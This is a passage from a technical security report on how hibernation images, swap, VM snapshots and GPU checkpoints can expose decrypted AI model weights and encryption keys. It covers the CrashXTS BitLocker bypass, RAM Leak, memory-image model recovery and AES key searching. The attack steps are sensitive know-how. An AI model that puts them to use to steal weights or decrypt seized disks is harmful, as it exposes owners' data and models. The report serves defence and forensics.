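Windows leaves free pages out of the hibernation image, so a model loader can exclude its plaintext buffers by returning them to Windows before the machine hibernates, even if it never overwrote them. But memory that the program's own allocator holds for reuse still counts as in use.

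A hibernation image is much easier to interpret than swap because hiberfil.sys records where each page belongs, which swap does not, and the image includes the page tables. From one Windows 10 file, Sylve and colleagues recovered 367,296 pages, about 1.5 GB, and listed the programs that had been running. A thief could rebuild a program's memory in the same way and recover decrypted weights in order. The image is compressed, but Microsoft has published the algorithms, so decompressing it adds only one step.

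If BitLocker had unlocked the disk when the machine hibernated, the hibernation image also contains the disk's encryption key, according to *A Decade of BitLocker Vulnerabilities* (Afonin, 2026). The survey comes from Elcomsoft, which sells tools for decrypting seized disks. The key is safe while the image is encrypted, because a thief would already need that key to decrypt the image. If the image is written to disk in plaintext, a thief can read the key and use it to decrypt every file on the drive.

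### A separate driver for the dump path

Before Windows writes the hibernation image, it freezes the drivers that normally handle the disk. It then uses the dump stack, a small set of storage drivers that also saves memory for debugging after a crash. Microsoft's *Problem description* explains that these drivers bypass the file system and the volume manager, and that originally nobody could add other drivers to them. They also bypass BitLocker's ordinary driver, fvevol.sys.

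Since Windows Vista SP1 and Windows Server 2008, Microsoft has allowed filter drivers in the dump stack to process data on its way to the disk. Microsoft's *Crash dump filter drivers* gives the example of encrypting the hibernation or crash dump file.

Microsoft's *BitLocker Dump Filter Security Policy Document* (2023) describes two main functions of BitLocker's filter, dumpfve.sys. One obtains the disk's encryption key. The other receives a piece of memory and its destination on the disk, encrypts it and passes the ciphertext on. It needs the destination because BitLocker's ciphertext depends on its position on the disk, and the program that resumes Windows must be able to decrypt the file like any other part of the disk.

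Other disk encryption software has to do the same. VeraCrypt, an open-source program, has its own dump filter, which returns an error if its ciphers fail a self-test or if the dump would go to a drive other than the system drive.

A server with hibernation turned off still needs such a filter, because it may write its memory to disk when it crashes, and that memory can include a model key.

NIST lists the Windows driver dumpfve.sys among its validated cryptographic modules and describes it as a filter that "ensures that all data is encrypted" before it reaches the disk. That is true only if Windows loads the filter, and Windows decides what to load from a registry list called DumpFilters. The validation covered the driver, but the weakness was in how Windows handled the list.

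### What AES-XTS does not detect

The registry is stored on the encrypted disk, so someone who has only the disk can't read or edit the list, but they can change the ciphertext.

Since Windows 10, BitLocker has encrypted disks by default with AES in a mode called XTS. It divides each disk sector into 16-byte blocks and uses two keys, K1 and K2. For block j of sector n, it first computes a value called the tweak, which depends only on the position:

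T = E(K2, n) × α^j

Here E is AES encryption, α is a fixed constant, and the multiplication takes place in a finite field. BitLocker then encrypts the plaintext P into the ciphertext C:

C = E(K1, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

To decrypt, BitLocker computes P = D(K1, C ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where D is AES decryption and ⊕ is bitwise exclusive or. If an attacker changes even one bit of C, P becomes 16 bytes that look random. No other block appears in the formula, so the rest of the sector decrypts normally.

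Cipher-block chaining, the mode Provos used for OpenBSD's swap, gives an attacker more control than XTS does. Flipping a bit in one ciphertext block scrambles that block's plaintext but flips the same bit in the next block's plaintext, so an attacker who knows what the next block contains can change it to something useful. XTS prevents this, but an attacker can still randomise a block or restore an older version of it, which decrypts correctly because the key and position have not changed.

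XTS cannot detect any of these changes. hackyboiz's *Unlocking BitLocker*, a post on a security research blog, describes a test in which the researchers created a 16 MiB file on a BitLocker disk, recorded its hash, locked the disk, and altered one of the file's ciphertext blocks. When they unlocked the disk, the file opened with a different hash. The change had randomised the 16 bytes of that block and left its neighbours intact.

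BitLocker could detect tampering by storing an authentication tag, a short value that only someone with the key can compute, for each sector. A 16-byte tag for every 4,096-byte sector would take about 0.4% of the disk. But ordinary sectors have no spare room, so BitLocker would have to store the tags elsewhere and keep them consistent with the data through a power failure. hackyboiz adds that Microsoft would have to redesign how Windows starts, recovers and saves crash dumps, and that a little accidental damage might make a whole disk unusable. The tags would also not stop an attacker from restoring an old sector together with its old tag.

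Windows 11 uses authenticated encryption for one part of the hibernation file. Twinkle found that Windows saves the memory of the secure kernel, a small protected part of the system, in its own section and encrypts it with AES-GCM. This mode produces a tag, which the resume program checks. The memory of ordinary programs, including a model server, is in the main part of the file and relies on BitLocker alone.

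### One damaged block

Maxim Suhanov, a forensics researcher, found a way to use this kind of damage to leak data, and called the method CrashXTS. Microsoft assigned it CVE-2025-21210.

A registry file is a tree in which each entry stores the positions of its data. The attacker randomises the 16-byte block containing the position that leads to the DumpFilters list. They can't choose the new value, but almost any random value works because it points to nothing useful. At the next start, Windows can't find the list, so it sets up the dump stack without dumpfve.sys, as if the owner had configured no filters, and continues normally. When the machine next hibernates, Windows writes its memory in plaintext to the otherwise encrypted disk.

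hackyboiz compared the start of the hibernation file before and after the attack. Before, it looked like random bytes. Afterwards it began with the letters HIBR, the signature of an unencrypted hibernation image.

The attacker then needs access to the disk once more to copy the hibernation image. They extract the disk's encryption key from the image and decrypt everything else, including files that no program had open when the machine hibernated.

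AES-XTS worked as designed, although SC Media reported this as an attack on it. It kept the data secret and confined the damage to one block. The flaw was that Windows wrote the hibernation image unencrypted when the list of filters was missing, which engineers call failing open. If Windows had refused to write the image whenever BitLocker was on and its filter was absent, the same damage would only have stopped the machine from hibernating. Ubuntu's swap encryption also failed open, because the machine used plaintext swap when the encrypted device could not start.

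### Refusing to start

Microsoft released an update on 14 January 2025. According to IAES Journal, the updated fvevol.sys checks that dumpfve.sys is still in the DumpFilters list, and Windows will not start if it is missing. hackyboiz shows decompiled code with a similar check, which stops if the filter is missing or if Windows cannot read the list. The post presents this as how Windows normally works, but the attack could hardly have succeeded if the check had been there before the update.

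Refusing to start is stricter than refusing to hibernate, and it also protects crash dumps, which Windows may have to write at any moment. However, accidental damage to this part of the registry now keeps the machine from starting. An attacker can cause the same failure on purpose, but anyone able to change the disk could already do that by destroying other data.

The update covers versions of Windows back to Server 2008, one of the first with filter support, so the weakness was probably about as old as the filter mechanism.

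The check covers only one setting. XTS still cannot detect damage, so any other security setting that Windows ignores when unreadable could cause a similar problem. XTS also cannot detect that someone has restored an old copy of the whole disk, so an attacker who copied the disk before the update could probably restore the vulnerable version of Windows. The key recovered from it would also decrypt the current data, unless the owner had since re-encrypted the disk with a new key.

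### How practical the attack was

Microsoft's *Windows BitLocker Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 4.2 out of 10. The potential loss of secrecy is high, but the attacker needs repeated physical access to the disk and information specific to the machine. Microsoft also rated exploitation "more likely", although it knew of no attacks and described exploit code as unproven.

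hackyboiz considers the attack hard to repeat. The layout of the registry depends on which updates and drivers each machine has received, so a block that works on one machine may be useless on another. The attacker has to analyse every disk from the beginning, which the post says makes automation virtually impossible. That makes CrashXTS a poor method for a thief with a hundred stolen laptops, but it matters less to someone who wants the contents of one particular machine.

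Accounts disagree about what access the attacker needs. Afonin lists write access to the system disk before Windows starts, usually gained through another BitLocker attack. Microsoft's advisory lists only access to the hard disk. This fits the mechanism better, because the attacker damages ciphertext without having to unlock the disk or edit the registry.

The difficulty also depends on how BitLocker releases its key. By default, the TPM, a security chip in the computer, releases it automatically if the machine starts with approved software, so a thief can start a stolen laptop as far as the login screen without a password. Shutting it down from there usually writes a hibernation file, because Windows saves the kernel's memory to make the next start faster. That file contains the disk's key, though none of the owner's open documents. If BitLocker requires a PIN at startup, the thief would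 have to return the disk, wait for the owner to use the machine and then take the disk again.

The severity score assumes a physical machine. If Windows runs in a virtual machine, repeated access is no obstacle for the host's administrator.

### Later attacks on the same file

CrashXTS inspired another attack, RAM Leak, which a researcher known as Rairii published in May 2026. The Windows boot manager can load a file into memory and treat it as a small disk. According to Afonin, the boot manager does not check which disk the file comes from, so under some conditions an attacker can make it load a file from the BitLocker disk after the TPM has released the key. The boot manager later erases the key but leaves the decrypted file in memory, where the attacker can read it.

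The hibernation file is a good target because it contains the disk's key and compression helps it fit into memory. The attacker can also load the page file, which is Windows' swap. RAM Leak works even when the filter is present and the image is properly encrypted on the disk, because the boot manager decrypts the image for the attacker.

Afonin writes that Microsoft closed the report as low priority and is not fixing the problem. Requiring a PIN prevents the attack because the TPM does not release the key without it. Several other attacks in the survey obtain the disk's key directly, and a PIN stops most of those too. Afonin describes BitLocker without a PIN as "close to decorative" against an informed attacker. Elcomsoft has a commercial interest in showing that disks can be opened, but the recommendation to use a PIN works against that interest.

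If a machine has no disk encryption, an attacker may also be able to forge the hibernation file. Twinkle points out that only a simple checksum protects the main part of the file, and that the header contains the address where the processor continues after the resume. Someone who can write to the disk could change the memory contents and that address, then recompute the checksum. This could make Windows run the attacker's code in the kernel, where the code could wait for a program to decrypt its next key.

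### What remains after a resume

Windows no longer needs the hibernation image after it resumes. Nicolas Ruff and Matt Suiche reported in 2007 that Windows XP erased only the beginning of the file, and later versions up to Windows 7 did the same. The rest stayed on the disk until another hibernation overwrote it. If the owner rarely hibernated the machine, the file could contain data from months or years earlier.

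Sylve and colleagues tested how this changed in later versions. They installed Windows on a newly formatted drive, hibernated the machine, and removed the drive to copy the hibernation file. Then they put the drive back, resumed Windows and copied the file again. They repeated the test with different kinds of shutdown, on Windows 7 and five releases of Windows 8 and 10.

| State of the machine | Contents in Windows 7 | Contents in Windows 8 to 10 |
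|---|---|---|
| Off after hibernating | Complete image | Complete image |
| Running after a resume | Last image without its first 4,096 bytes | Header, then zeros |
| Off after a shutdown with the command `shutdown /s` | Last image without its first 4,096 bytes | Header, then zeros |
| Off after a shutdown from the Windows menu | Last image without its first 4,096 bytes | New image of the kernel, with little from other programs |

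Losing the first 4,096 bytes made little difference on Windows 7. Those bytes held the header, which gave the position of the first set of data, but forensic tools could find that position by searching for the marker that precedes every compressed block.

The newer behaviour protects a running machine well, because an intruder who copies the file finds almost nothing in it. It helps much less against a thief who steals a switched-off laptop. The file contains the whole image if the owner hibernated the laptop, and still contains the kernel's memory if they shut it down from the menu. An owner can avoid this by shutting down with `shutdown /s`, or by turning off hibernation and the fast startup that depends on it.

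Some embedded versions of Windows deliberately keep the image. A feature called Hibernate Once/Resume Many starts a device, such as a kiosk, from the same image every time, so any key that was in memory when the manufacturer made the image stays on the disk for as long as the device uses that image.

Windows 11 may handle the old image differently again. Twinkle found that the kernel in the ARM64 version doesn't overwrite the image after a resume. It keeps the header and sends the drive a discard command, which marks the rest as no longer needed. If a solid-state drive acts on the command, the file then reads as zeros. On a magnetic disk, or a drive that ignores the command, the old image remains.

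This finding comes from an AI agent's reading of disassembled code, so it needs independent confirmation on a real machine. It does not necessarily contradict the earlier tests, because the file may read as zeros on a solid-state drive whether Windows overwrote the data or discarded it. A tester could find out which method Windows uses by hibernating and resuming a Windows 11 ARM machine with a magnetic disk, then reading the file.

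### Data from before a reinstallation

A hibernation file can also preserve data that was never part of a memory image. John McCash described such a case on the SANS forensics blog in the Windows 7 era. He was examining a laptop that had been formatted, restored to its factory installation, and then used by another person for six months. New files had overwritten most of the free space, and he expected to find little from the previous owner.

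His keyword searches nevertheless found old data near the middle of hiberfil.sys, which Windows had written to only days before he copied the disk. He also recovered five earlier versions of the file from Windows' automatic snapshots. Each held a different memory image, but the old data was identical and in the same place.

The file was 3.1 GB long, but the compressed memory image filled only the first 1.2 GB. The machine had little running when it hibernated, so the 5 GB memory dump compressed well. Windows had not cleared the remaining 1.9 GB when it created the file and had never written that far, so the space still held whatever had been on that part of the disk before. McCash called this area "hibernation slack".

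Once Windows assigns disk space to hiberfil.sys, no other file can overwrite that space, so data left there by deleted files can last as long as the hibernation file does. If a model loader had deleted a decrypted weight file shortly before Windows created hiberfil.sys, part of the model could have survived there through years of ordinary use.

Old memory images can survive in the same way. McCash noted that a smaller image may leave the end of a larger, earlier one in place. On Windows 7, a key could therefore remain on disk through several more hibernations, even though each wrote to the same file.

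Newer versions of Windows should leave less of this behind. In Sylve and colleagues' tests, Windows 8 and 10 cleared everything after the header at each resume, which would include the slack. Twinkle reports that Windows 11 on ARM64 also fills the file with zeros when creating or resizing it.

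## Hibernated virtual machines and snapshots of loaded models

Linux writes its hibernation image to free space in a swap partition or swap file, not to a dedicated file like Windows' hiberfil.sys. Who can read the image afterwards depends on how the administrator set up swap.

A random swap key rules out hibernation, because at the next start the only copy of the key is inside the image that it encrypts. An administrator who wants hibernation needs a permanent key. Steinmetz's *How to use dm-crypt and swsusp together* describes the usual arrangement. A small start-up system asks for a pass phrase or reads the key from a USB stick, opens the encrypted swap device, and then tells the kernel to resume. Anyone who later obtains the pass phrase can decrypt old images and old swap.

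A swap limit of zero, like OpenBao's, doesn't keep a program's memory out of the hibernation image, because the kernel writes the image directly to the swap device and doesn't count it against any program's limit.

Locking enough memory can prevent hibernation. At resume, the kernel loads the image into unused memory before copying it back into place, so the image can take up at most half of memory. If programs use more than that, the kernel first moves some of their pages to ordinary swap. It can't move locked pages, so hibernation may fail if a program has locked more than half of memory, according to the Linux kernel documentation. Zhu and colleagues' loader peaked at 181 GiB on a 192 GiB server, and would have blocked hibernation at that point if it had called mlockall.

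### What a resume leaves in swap

Linux leaves the hibernation image on disk after a resume. When the machine hibernates, the kernel replaces a ten-byte signature in the header of the swap area with one that marks a hibernation image. At the next start, the kernel finds this mark and restores the original signature before loading the image.

The resumed kernel has no record of the image, because its list of used swap space comes from the snapshot, which it took before writing the image. It therefore treats the space the image occupies as free and overwrites it only as it swaps out other pages. The header still gives the position of the image's first block, so a thief doesn't have to search for it. Windows 7, by contrast, erased the header of its hibernation file.

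The kernel documentation describes an option called "Encrypt suspend image". It encrypted each image with a temporary key, stored the key on the swap device, and destroyed the key after resuming. This made the old image unreadable after a resume, but it could not protect the image while the machine was off, because the key was on the same disk. The current code compresses the image but does not encrypt it, so an administrator who relied on the documentation would get an unencrypted image. Running mkswap after a resume doesn't help much, because it writes a new header but leaves the old data in place.

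### Why a locked-down kernel refuses to hibernate

Many Linux machines can't hibernate because their kernel runs in a mode called lockdown. Ubuntu, Fedora and some other distributions turn lockdown on when Secure Boot is active. Secure Boot checks the signature of each program in the start-up chain, and lockdown then stops root from modifying the running kernel.

Hibernation would let root get around both. Garrett (2021) explained in *Enable hibernation when Lockdown is enabled* that an attacker with root could turn off swap, write a forged hibernation image to the disk and restart the machine. Secure Boot would approve the genuine kernel, which would then load the forged image and replace itself with the attacker's code. Boyer, Howells and Garrett added the restriction on hibernation in 2019 and meant it to last until the kernel supported signed images.

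Lockdown blocks hibernation to protect the kernel from modification, which also keeps keys and weights from reaching the disk in a hibernation image. A server with Secure Boot may have this protection even if its administrator did not plan for it.

Checking that swap is encrypted would not make it safe to lift the restriction. In *Secure Hibernation in a Lockdown World*, slides for a May 2026 talk, Garrett points out that the early start-up files that set up the encryption are not signed. An attacker could replace them with files that open swap under a key the attacker chose.

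### A key that only the kernel can use

Garrett's solution encrypts the image with a key from the TPM, and at resume the kernel verifies that a genuine kernel created that key. The verification is the difficult part, because an attacker with root can ask the same TPM for a key.

A TPM has registers, called PCRs, that record what happened during start-up. Software can add to a register but can't set it to an arbitrary value. The TPM can also restrict a key so that it works only when certain registers hold specific values. In Garrett's design, the kernel reserves one register for itself, so other programs can't give that register the value the key requires.

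Older kernels don't reserve the register, though, and their signatures are still valid. An attacker could start one, put the register into the right state and create a key that looked genuine. New kernels would therefore also change a second register, PCR 5, early in start-up, before an attacker can run any code.

The first version of the design used PCR 23 as the reserved register, but other software already uses it. Garrett now creates an extra register in the TPM's own storage. The TPM does not include such registers in its record of how it created a key, so the kernel has to collect the proof separately:

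1. The kernel opens an audit session, in which the TPM keeps a running hash of every command and reply.
2. The kernel reads both registers, has the TPM create the key, and reads both registers again in case something changed them in between.
3. The TPM signs the hash.
4. The kernel encrypts the image and saves it with the key and the signed record.
5. At resume, the kernel checks the signature, the register values and that the record belongs to this key. Only then does it decrypt the image.

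This would also keep the image secret from someone who has only the drive, because the key works only with the original machine's TPM. A thief with the whole machine could still start it and let it resume as far as the login screen, as with BitLocker without a PIN. An earlier patch series could mix in a user-supplied key, which would prevent that.

Garrett described the work in May as "implemented but hacky" and promised cleaner patches. He also listed the design's complexity as a risk and wrote that Google had abandoned the approach because it requires strict control over access to the TPM.

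In March 2026 Forbes Cañizares posted a set of patches, *TPM2 image encryption to allow hibernation under lockdown*, with code written mostly by Anthropic's AI model Claude. They encrypt the hibernation image in chunks with AES-GCM, so the kernel would detect any change, and include each chunk's number in the calculation so an attacker can't reorder the chunks. Garrett replied that letting the administrator choose the register introduced a risk he needed to think about. He added that the patches depend on security assumptions that the existing code documents poorly, and offered to write them down first.

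In July, Sean Rhodes proposed a start-up option to allow hibernation under lockdown, for machines that protect the image in some other way. He withdrew it about an hour later, saying the approach was wrong and he would send a second version. Bouchinet (2026), replying in *Allow hibernation opt-in when locked down*, agreed that any solution should do more than switch lockdown off, and said there had been no recent news of Garrett's patches.

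### Hibernation in the cloud

Cloud customers can hibernate a virtual machine to stop paying for its processor while keeping its programs ready to resume. The three largest providers implement hibernation differently.

Amazon EC2 signals the guest's operating system, which saves its memory to the root volume and shuts down, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 instance hibernation works*. Microsoft's *Hibernation for Azure virtual machines* describes the same procedure for Azure. Google Compute Engine only signals the guest to sleep, and Google's own systems then copy the guest's memory to storage, according to Google Cloud's *Suspend, stop, or reset Compute Engine instances*.

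| | Amazon EC2 | Azure | Google Compute Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What writes the memory | The guest | The guest | Google's systems |
| Where it goes | Root volume | Operating system disk | Separate persistent storage |
| Largest machine | Under 150 GiB for Linux, 16 GiB for Windows | 64 GB, or 112 GB for some GPU machines | 208 GB |
| Machines with GPUs | None on the list | A few types | No |
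| Confidential VMs | Not mentioned in the hibernation rules | None on the list | No |

If the guest writes its own hibernation image, the guest's owner can encrypt the image before the provider receives it. The owner encrypts swap with dm-crypt, using a key that the provider doesn't have, and supplies the key again at each resume. This doesn't work on Google Compute Engine, because the saved memory never passes through the guest's disk encryption. If the guest has a disk key, the saved memory also contains that key.

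Without such a setup, the image has only the provider's encryption. EC2 requires an encrypted root volume for hibernation and checks for it before the machine starts. Amazon's key management service holds the key, which the customer can choose to control. Azure and Google encrypt stored data by default with keys that they manage. Provider encryption protects the image if someone steals a drive from a data centre, but the provider's systems handle both the key and the plaintext. A customer who controls the key can at least destroy it, which makes every copy of the image unreadable.

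AWS's *Prerequisites for EC2 instance hibernation* warns that EC2's check applies only to hibernation started through Amazon's own tools. If an administrator starts it inside the guest with the ordinary Linux or Windows command, the guest can write its memory to an unencrypted volume. Azure advises against hibernating from inside the guest because the customer keeps paying for the machine. Google ignores hibernation requests made inside the guest, according to Google Cloud's *Suspend or resume a Compute Engine instance*.

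Amazon and Google support hibernation for up to 60 days, after which Google ends the suspension and the machine loses its saved memory. On EC2, the hibernation image is stored on the root volume, so a backup of the volume made during hibernation also contains the guest's memory and can outlast the virtual machine by years.

A program may also have little control over when its machine hibernates. Amazon sells spare capacity at a discount as Spot Instances, which it can hibernate when it needs the hardware back. AWS promises two minutes' notice, which is enough time for a model server to overwrite its keys if it has code to detect the notice.

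Secure Boot prevents hibernation on virtual machines, as it does on physical ones. EC2 can't hibernate a virtual machine that uses it, and Microsoft's *Hibernating Linux virtual machines* excludes Linux machines with Trusted Launch, an Azure feature that includes Secure Boot. Lockdown is probably the reason in both cases, although neither Amazon nor Microsoft gives one.

Limits on memory and GPUs rule out cloud hibernation for most machines that serve large models, so it is a bigger concern for smaller servers, such as one that runs Vault or distributes model keys.

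### When the host takes the snapshot

The owner of a host can save a guest's memory without the guest's cooperation. Common hypervisors can pause a virtual machine and write all of its memory to a file, for backups, maintenance or debugging. This works even if the guest's kernel has locked the pages, turned off swap and refused to hibernate, because the hypervisor reads the physical memory underneath.

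A virtual machine snapshot can include the GPU's state. NVIDIA supports suspending and resuming virtual machines that use its virtual GPUs, for purposes such as planned maintenance and freeing GPUs for other work. For a model server, the saved state would include the weights in GPU memory.

A confidential VM prevents an ordinary snapshot of this kind because the host can read only ciphertext. This is consistent with Google's rule that customers can't suspend confidential VMs. Customers who try get an error, and Google Cloud recommends that they create a regular instance and delete the confidential one, which makes suspension possible but removes the protection from the host. On Azure, none of the machine types listed in Microsoft's *About Azure confidential VMs* are among those that Microsoft supports for hibernation.

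AWS lists the M6a family, which offers AMD's memory encryption for confidential VMs, as supporting hibernation, but doesn't say whether hibernation works when that encryption is on. If it did, the guest would decrypt its memory and write the plaintext to the root volume, as it does when it swaps.

### Saving a loaded model server

Companies that serve models can deliberately snapshot a server's memory to avoid repeating a slow startup. Starting a model server means loading libraries, reading weights, copying them to the GPU and often compiling code for it, which can take minutes. If a service starts servers only when requests arrive, its users have to wait. The service can instead save one server's memory once it is ready and restore later servers from that snapshot.

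The standard tool for saving a running program on Linux is CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace). It stops the program, lists its memory regions and open files, and injects a small piece of code that sends out the contents of its pages. CRIU writes these pages to image files, along with an index of their addresses. It leaves out unchanged pages of mapped files because it can read those from the original files later. If a loader has mapped an encrypted model and decrypted it into its heap, the image therefore contains the plaintext but not the ciphertext.

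CRIU can't read GPU memory by itself. In 2024 NVIDIA released a tool called cuda-checkpoint that moves it to where CRIU can:

1. It blocks new requests to the GPU and waits for current work to finish.
2. It copies the contents of GPU memory into the program's main memory.
3. It releases the GPU.
4. CRIU saves the program as usual, including the copied data.

To restore the server, CRIU rebuilds the program, and NVIDIA's driver copies the data back to the same addresses on a GPU.

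CRIUgpu, which Stoyanov and colleagues described in 2025, combines these tools so that one command saves both kinds of memory. Earlier systems recorded a program's requests to the GPU so they could replay them after a restart, and the recording slowed the program the whole time it ran. CRIUgpu avoids this slowdown because the driver saves the GPU's state only when someone takes a snapshot.

A server that runs its model entirely on GPUs can normally overwrite the plaintext weights in main memory once they are on the GPUs. Taking a snapshot copies all of them back into main memory, in ordinary anonymous pages. If the machine is short of memory, the kernel may also write part of the model to swap before CRIU has saved anything.

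The image can be much larger than the model. By default, vLLM reserves about 90% of a GPU's memory, or 72 GB on an 80 GB GPU. A model with 8 billion parameters needs only 16 GB of that, and most of the rest is a cache for intermediate results from users' prompts. A drive that writes 2 GB per second would take 36 seconds to save all 72 GB. Releasing the cache first would reduce this to about 16 GB and eight seconds. If the server has already answered requests, releasing the cache also keeps users' data out of the image.

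Modal, a company that rents out GPUs by the second, introduced GPU snapshots in 2025 and reported that some models started up to ten times faster. It saves the GPU's state with NVIDIA's checkpoint functions and uses gVisor, a sandbox developed by Google, instead of CRIU to save the rest of the program. Developers mark which start-up code runs before the snapshot and which runs after each restore.

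If the server decrypts an encrypted model's weights before the snapshot, the snapshot contains the complete model in plaintext. Only the first server goes through the attestation check, and every restored server can use the model without contacting the key server. If the server instead decrypts the weights after each restore, the snapshot contains no secrets, but most of the time saved is lost. A developer can also overwrite the model key before the snapshot and keep the decrypted weights. This protects other models encrypted under the same key, but not the one in the snapshot.

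Whoever stores the snapshots has to treat them like the decrypted model file. CRIU doesn't encrypt its images, so they need encrypted storage and a deletion date. A customer of a snapshot service would want to know who holds the storage key, how long the operator keeps old snapshots, and whether it copies them to other machines. Replacing the model key after a leak doesn't protect weights already stored in a snapshot.

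### Rebuilding a model from a memory image

A thief may be able to use a process snapshot without understanding its contents. With the same program files, a suitable GPU and a compatible driver, they can restore the server and send it prompts. An image of a whole machine takes more work because the thief has to find the model among everything else in memory.

*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann et al., 2024) shows how to recover a model from a memory image, a method intended for forensic investigators. Some models keep learning after deployment, so an attacker may be able to corrupt one without touching the original file. An investigator who suspects that a traffic-sign classifier has a hidden backdoor needs the version that was running on the device, which may exist only in memory.

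Their tool, AiP, starts with the Python objects that TensorFlow and PyTorch use to describe a model. Oygenblik and colleagues outline the search in their slides:

1. AiP searches the Python program's heap for the object at the root of the model.
2. From there it collects the model's layers, along with the names and shapes of their tensors.
3. These objects don't lead directly to the tensors' data, so AiP searches the heap a second time for structures that could be tensors.
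4. It matches these candidates to the layers using the names, shapes and memory addresses it has collected.
5. It loads the recovered weights into a new program, where an investigator can test the model.

The researchers tested AiP on three versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch and recovered 30 models from main memory and GPU memory. They reported 100% accuracy, and all 30 models ran again in a new process.

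These were small models by current standards. The researchers trained them on CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs), LISA (traffic signs) and IMDB (film reviews). One tensor in the slides has the shape 3×3×3×32, and its 864 numbers take up 3,456 bytes at four bytes each, less than one memory page. The results don't prove that AiP would work on a 140 GB language model spread over several GPUs.

A larger model also has names and shapes for its tensors, so size alone probably wouldn't defeat the method. Software differences are a more likely obstacle. AiP depends on how a particular framework arranges its objects, so a new version may require changes to the tool. llama.cpp is written in C++ and has no Python objects to start from. AiP also has to follow addresses from one object to the next, which works in a full memory image but not in a few thousand unlabelled pages from swap.

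Recovered weights are also only part of a model. Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026) note in *Achieving Zen* that earlier methods recover a model's mathematical representation, such as its tensors, weights and biases. Their method combines this with the program code that uses it, so that others can reuse the model or trace its origin. A thief who takes a model with a well-known architecture can already get that code from a public library. The new method would matter more for a company that keeps its own architecture secret.

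### Finding AES keys in an image

Keys are easier to find than models. In 2008 a group led by J. Alex Halderman, which had shown how to recover keys from memory chips after the power was turned off, published aeskeyfind, a tool that searches for the key schedules AES makes from its keys.

For a 256-bit key, the schedule has 60 words of four bytes each, W0 to W59. The first eight words are the key, and each later word follows from earlier ones. The ninth, for example, is:

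W8 = W0 ⊕ S(rot(W7)) ⊕ c

Here rot rotates the four bytes of the word, S replaces each byte using a fixed table, and c is a constant. The tool treats the 32 bytes at each position in the image as a possible key, calculates what should come next, and compares the result with the bytes that actually follow. Random data would match the first calculated word about once in 4.3 billion positions. A 205 GB image might produce around 48 false matches, and comparing the next word would eliminate almost all of them.

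Unlike the trial decryption in the first section, this search doesn't need an encrypted file to test keys against. It finds any expanded AES key in the image, whether the key is for a model, a disk or a network connection. A companion tool, rsakeyfind, looks for RSA private keys by the standard format in which programs store them. An attacker who finds the guest's private key this way could decrypt a recorded message from the key server.

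A Linux hibernation image is compressed by default, so it must be decompressed before it can be searched. The tool looks for expanded AES key schedules, so it will miss a key that hasn't been expanded yet. It will also miss keys from some AES implementations that store the schedule in a rearranged form it can't detect. It tolerates a few wrong bits because it was designed for memory that had begun to decay.

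A loader that overwrites only the 32-byte model key can still leave the key schedule in memory, so it should also clear the cipher's working data before anyone takes a snapshot. OpenSSL clears this data when a program frees the cipher object, but a server that keeps the object for the next model also keeps the key in memory.

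## Paging and swap in confidential virtual machines

A host can't take a readable snapshot of a confidential VM, but pages from the VM's memory can still end up on the host's disk. If the host runs short of memory, it may evict some of the guest's pages, which it handles only as ciphertext. If the guest runs short, its own kernel may swap, which exposes plaintext to the host unless someone has set up encryption inside the guest.

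### Why the host can't just copy the ciphertext

AMD's server processors have supported SEV-SNP, the company's technology for confidential VMs, since 2021, according to Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) lists Azure, AWS and Google Cloud among the providers that use it.

The host can read the guest's memory in encrypted form, but it can't reliably swap out a page by saving those bytes to its own swap and copying them back later, because the encryption depends on the physical address. As enclaive's *SEV-SNP Concepts* explains, the same plaintext gives different ciphertext at different memory locations, much as BitLocker's ciphertext depends on its position on the disk. By the time the guest needs the page again, the host has probably given its old location to another program, and the bytes decrypt to nonsense anywhere else.

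Letting the host restore a page to its original location would not be safe either. The processor would still decrypt an old copy, so a malicious host could undo changes in the guest's memory. SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records the owner of every physical page. The processor checks the table on each write and blocks the host from writing to the guest's pages.

### How AMD's firmware swaps a page

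The host therefore needs help from the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip that manages the guests' keys. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes how its firmware swaps a page out:

1. The host locks the page's entry in the ownership table, so that nobody can reassign the page during the operation.
2. The firmware decrypts the page with the guest's memory key and encrypts it again under a second key, called the offline encryption key. The new ciphertext doesn't depend on the physical address.
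3. The firmware writes the ciphertext to another page, which the host can then save on any disk.
4. The firmware records the initialisation vector (IV), the authentication tag, the page's address inside the guest and its permissions in a 64-byte entry. The host can read this entry but can't change it.

To bring the page back, the host supplies the ciphertext and the location of the entry. The firmware decrypts the page and compares its tag with the recorded one. If the host has altered the page or supplied an older copy, the tags differ and the firmware returns an error. If the tags match, the firmware marks the entry as used and restores the page to the guest address in the entry, so the host can't move the page elsewhere or restore it twice.

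A malicious host might skip the firmware and give the guest a blank page instead. The guest would get an error when it tried to use that page, because a guest has to validate each new page before using it and the host can't do this for it.

A 4,096-byte page holds 64 entries, so if the host evicted a 140 GB model in pages of that size, the entries would take up about 2.2 GB of memory. The host can evict pages of entries in the same way and record them in further entries. The firmware can keep the last one, called the root entry, in an encrypted page of its own. SEV-SNP also supports 2 MB pages, which would reduce the entries for the whole model to about 4 MB.

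Intel had solved the same problem earlier for SGX, which protects part of a program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. Early SGX processors set aside only 128 MB for all enclaves, so the operating system often had to evict their pages. When a page is evicted, the processor encrypts it, computes a tag, and stores an 8-byte version number in protected memory. The processor rejects old copies by reloading a page only if its version still matches, then clearing the number.

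*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* modelled the firmware's interface, including page swapping, and found that most of the freshness properties it checked held. This kind of analysis normally assumes the encryption is perfect, so it would not catch a mistake in how the firmware chooses its IVs.

### An IV that was too short

In 2022, Google's researchers found such a mistake in a security review of the secure processor in AMD's third-generation server chips (Forshaw, 2022). *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) reports that the firmware encrypted swapped pages with AES-GCM but set only 64 bits of each IV at random, whereas AES-GCM normally uses 96.

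AES-GCM uses the key and the IV to produce a stream of bits, which it XORs with the plaintext. If two pages are encrypted with the same key and IV, they get the same stream, so XORing the two ciphertexts gives the XOR of the two plaintexts. If one of the pages contains public program code, the host can work out the other. A repeated IV also reveals the key that AES-GCM uses for its tags, which could let the host alter a swapped page without changing its tag.

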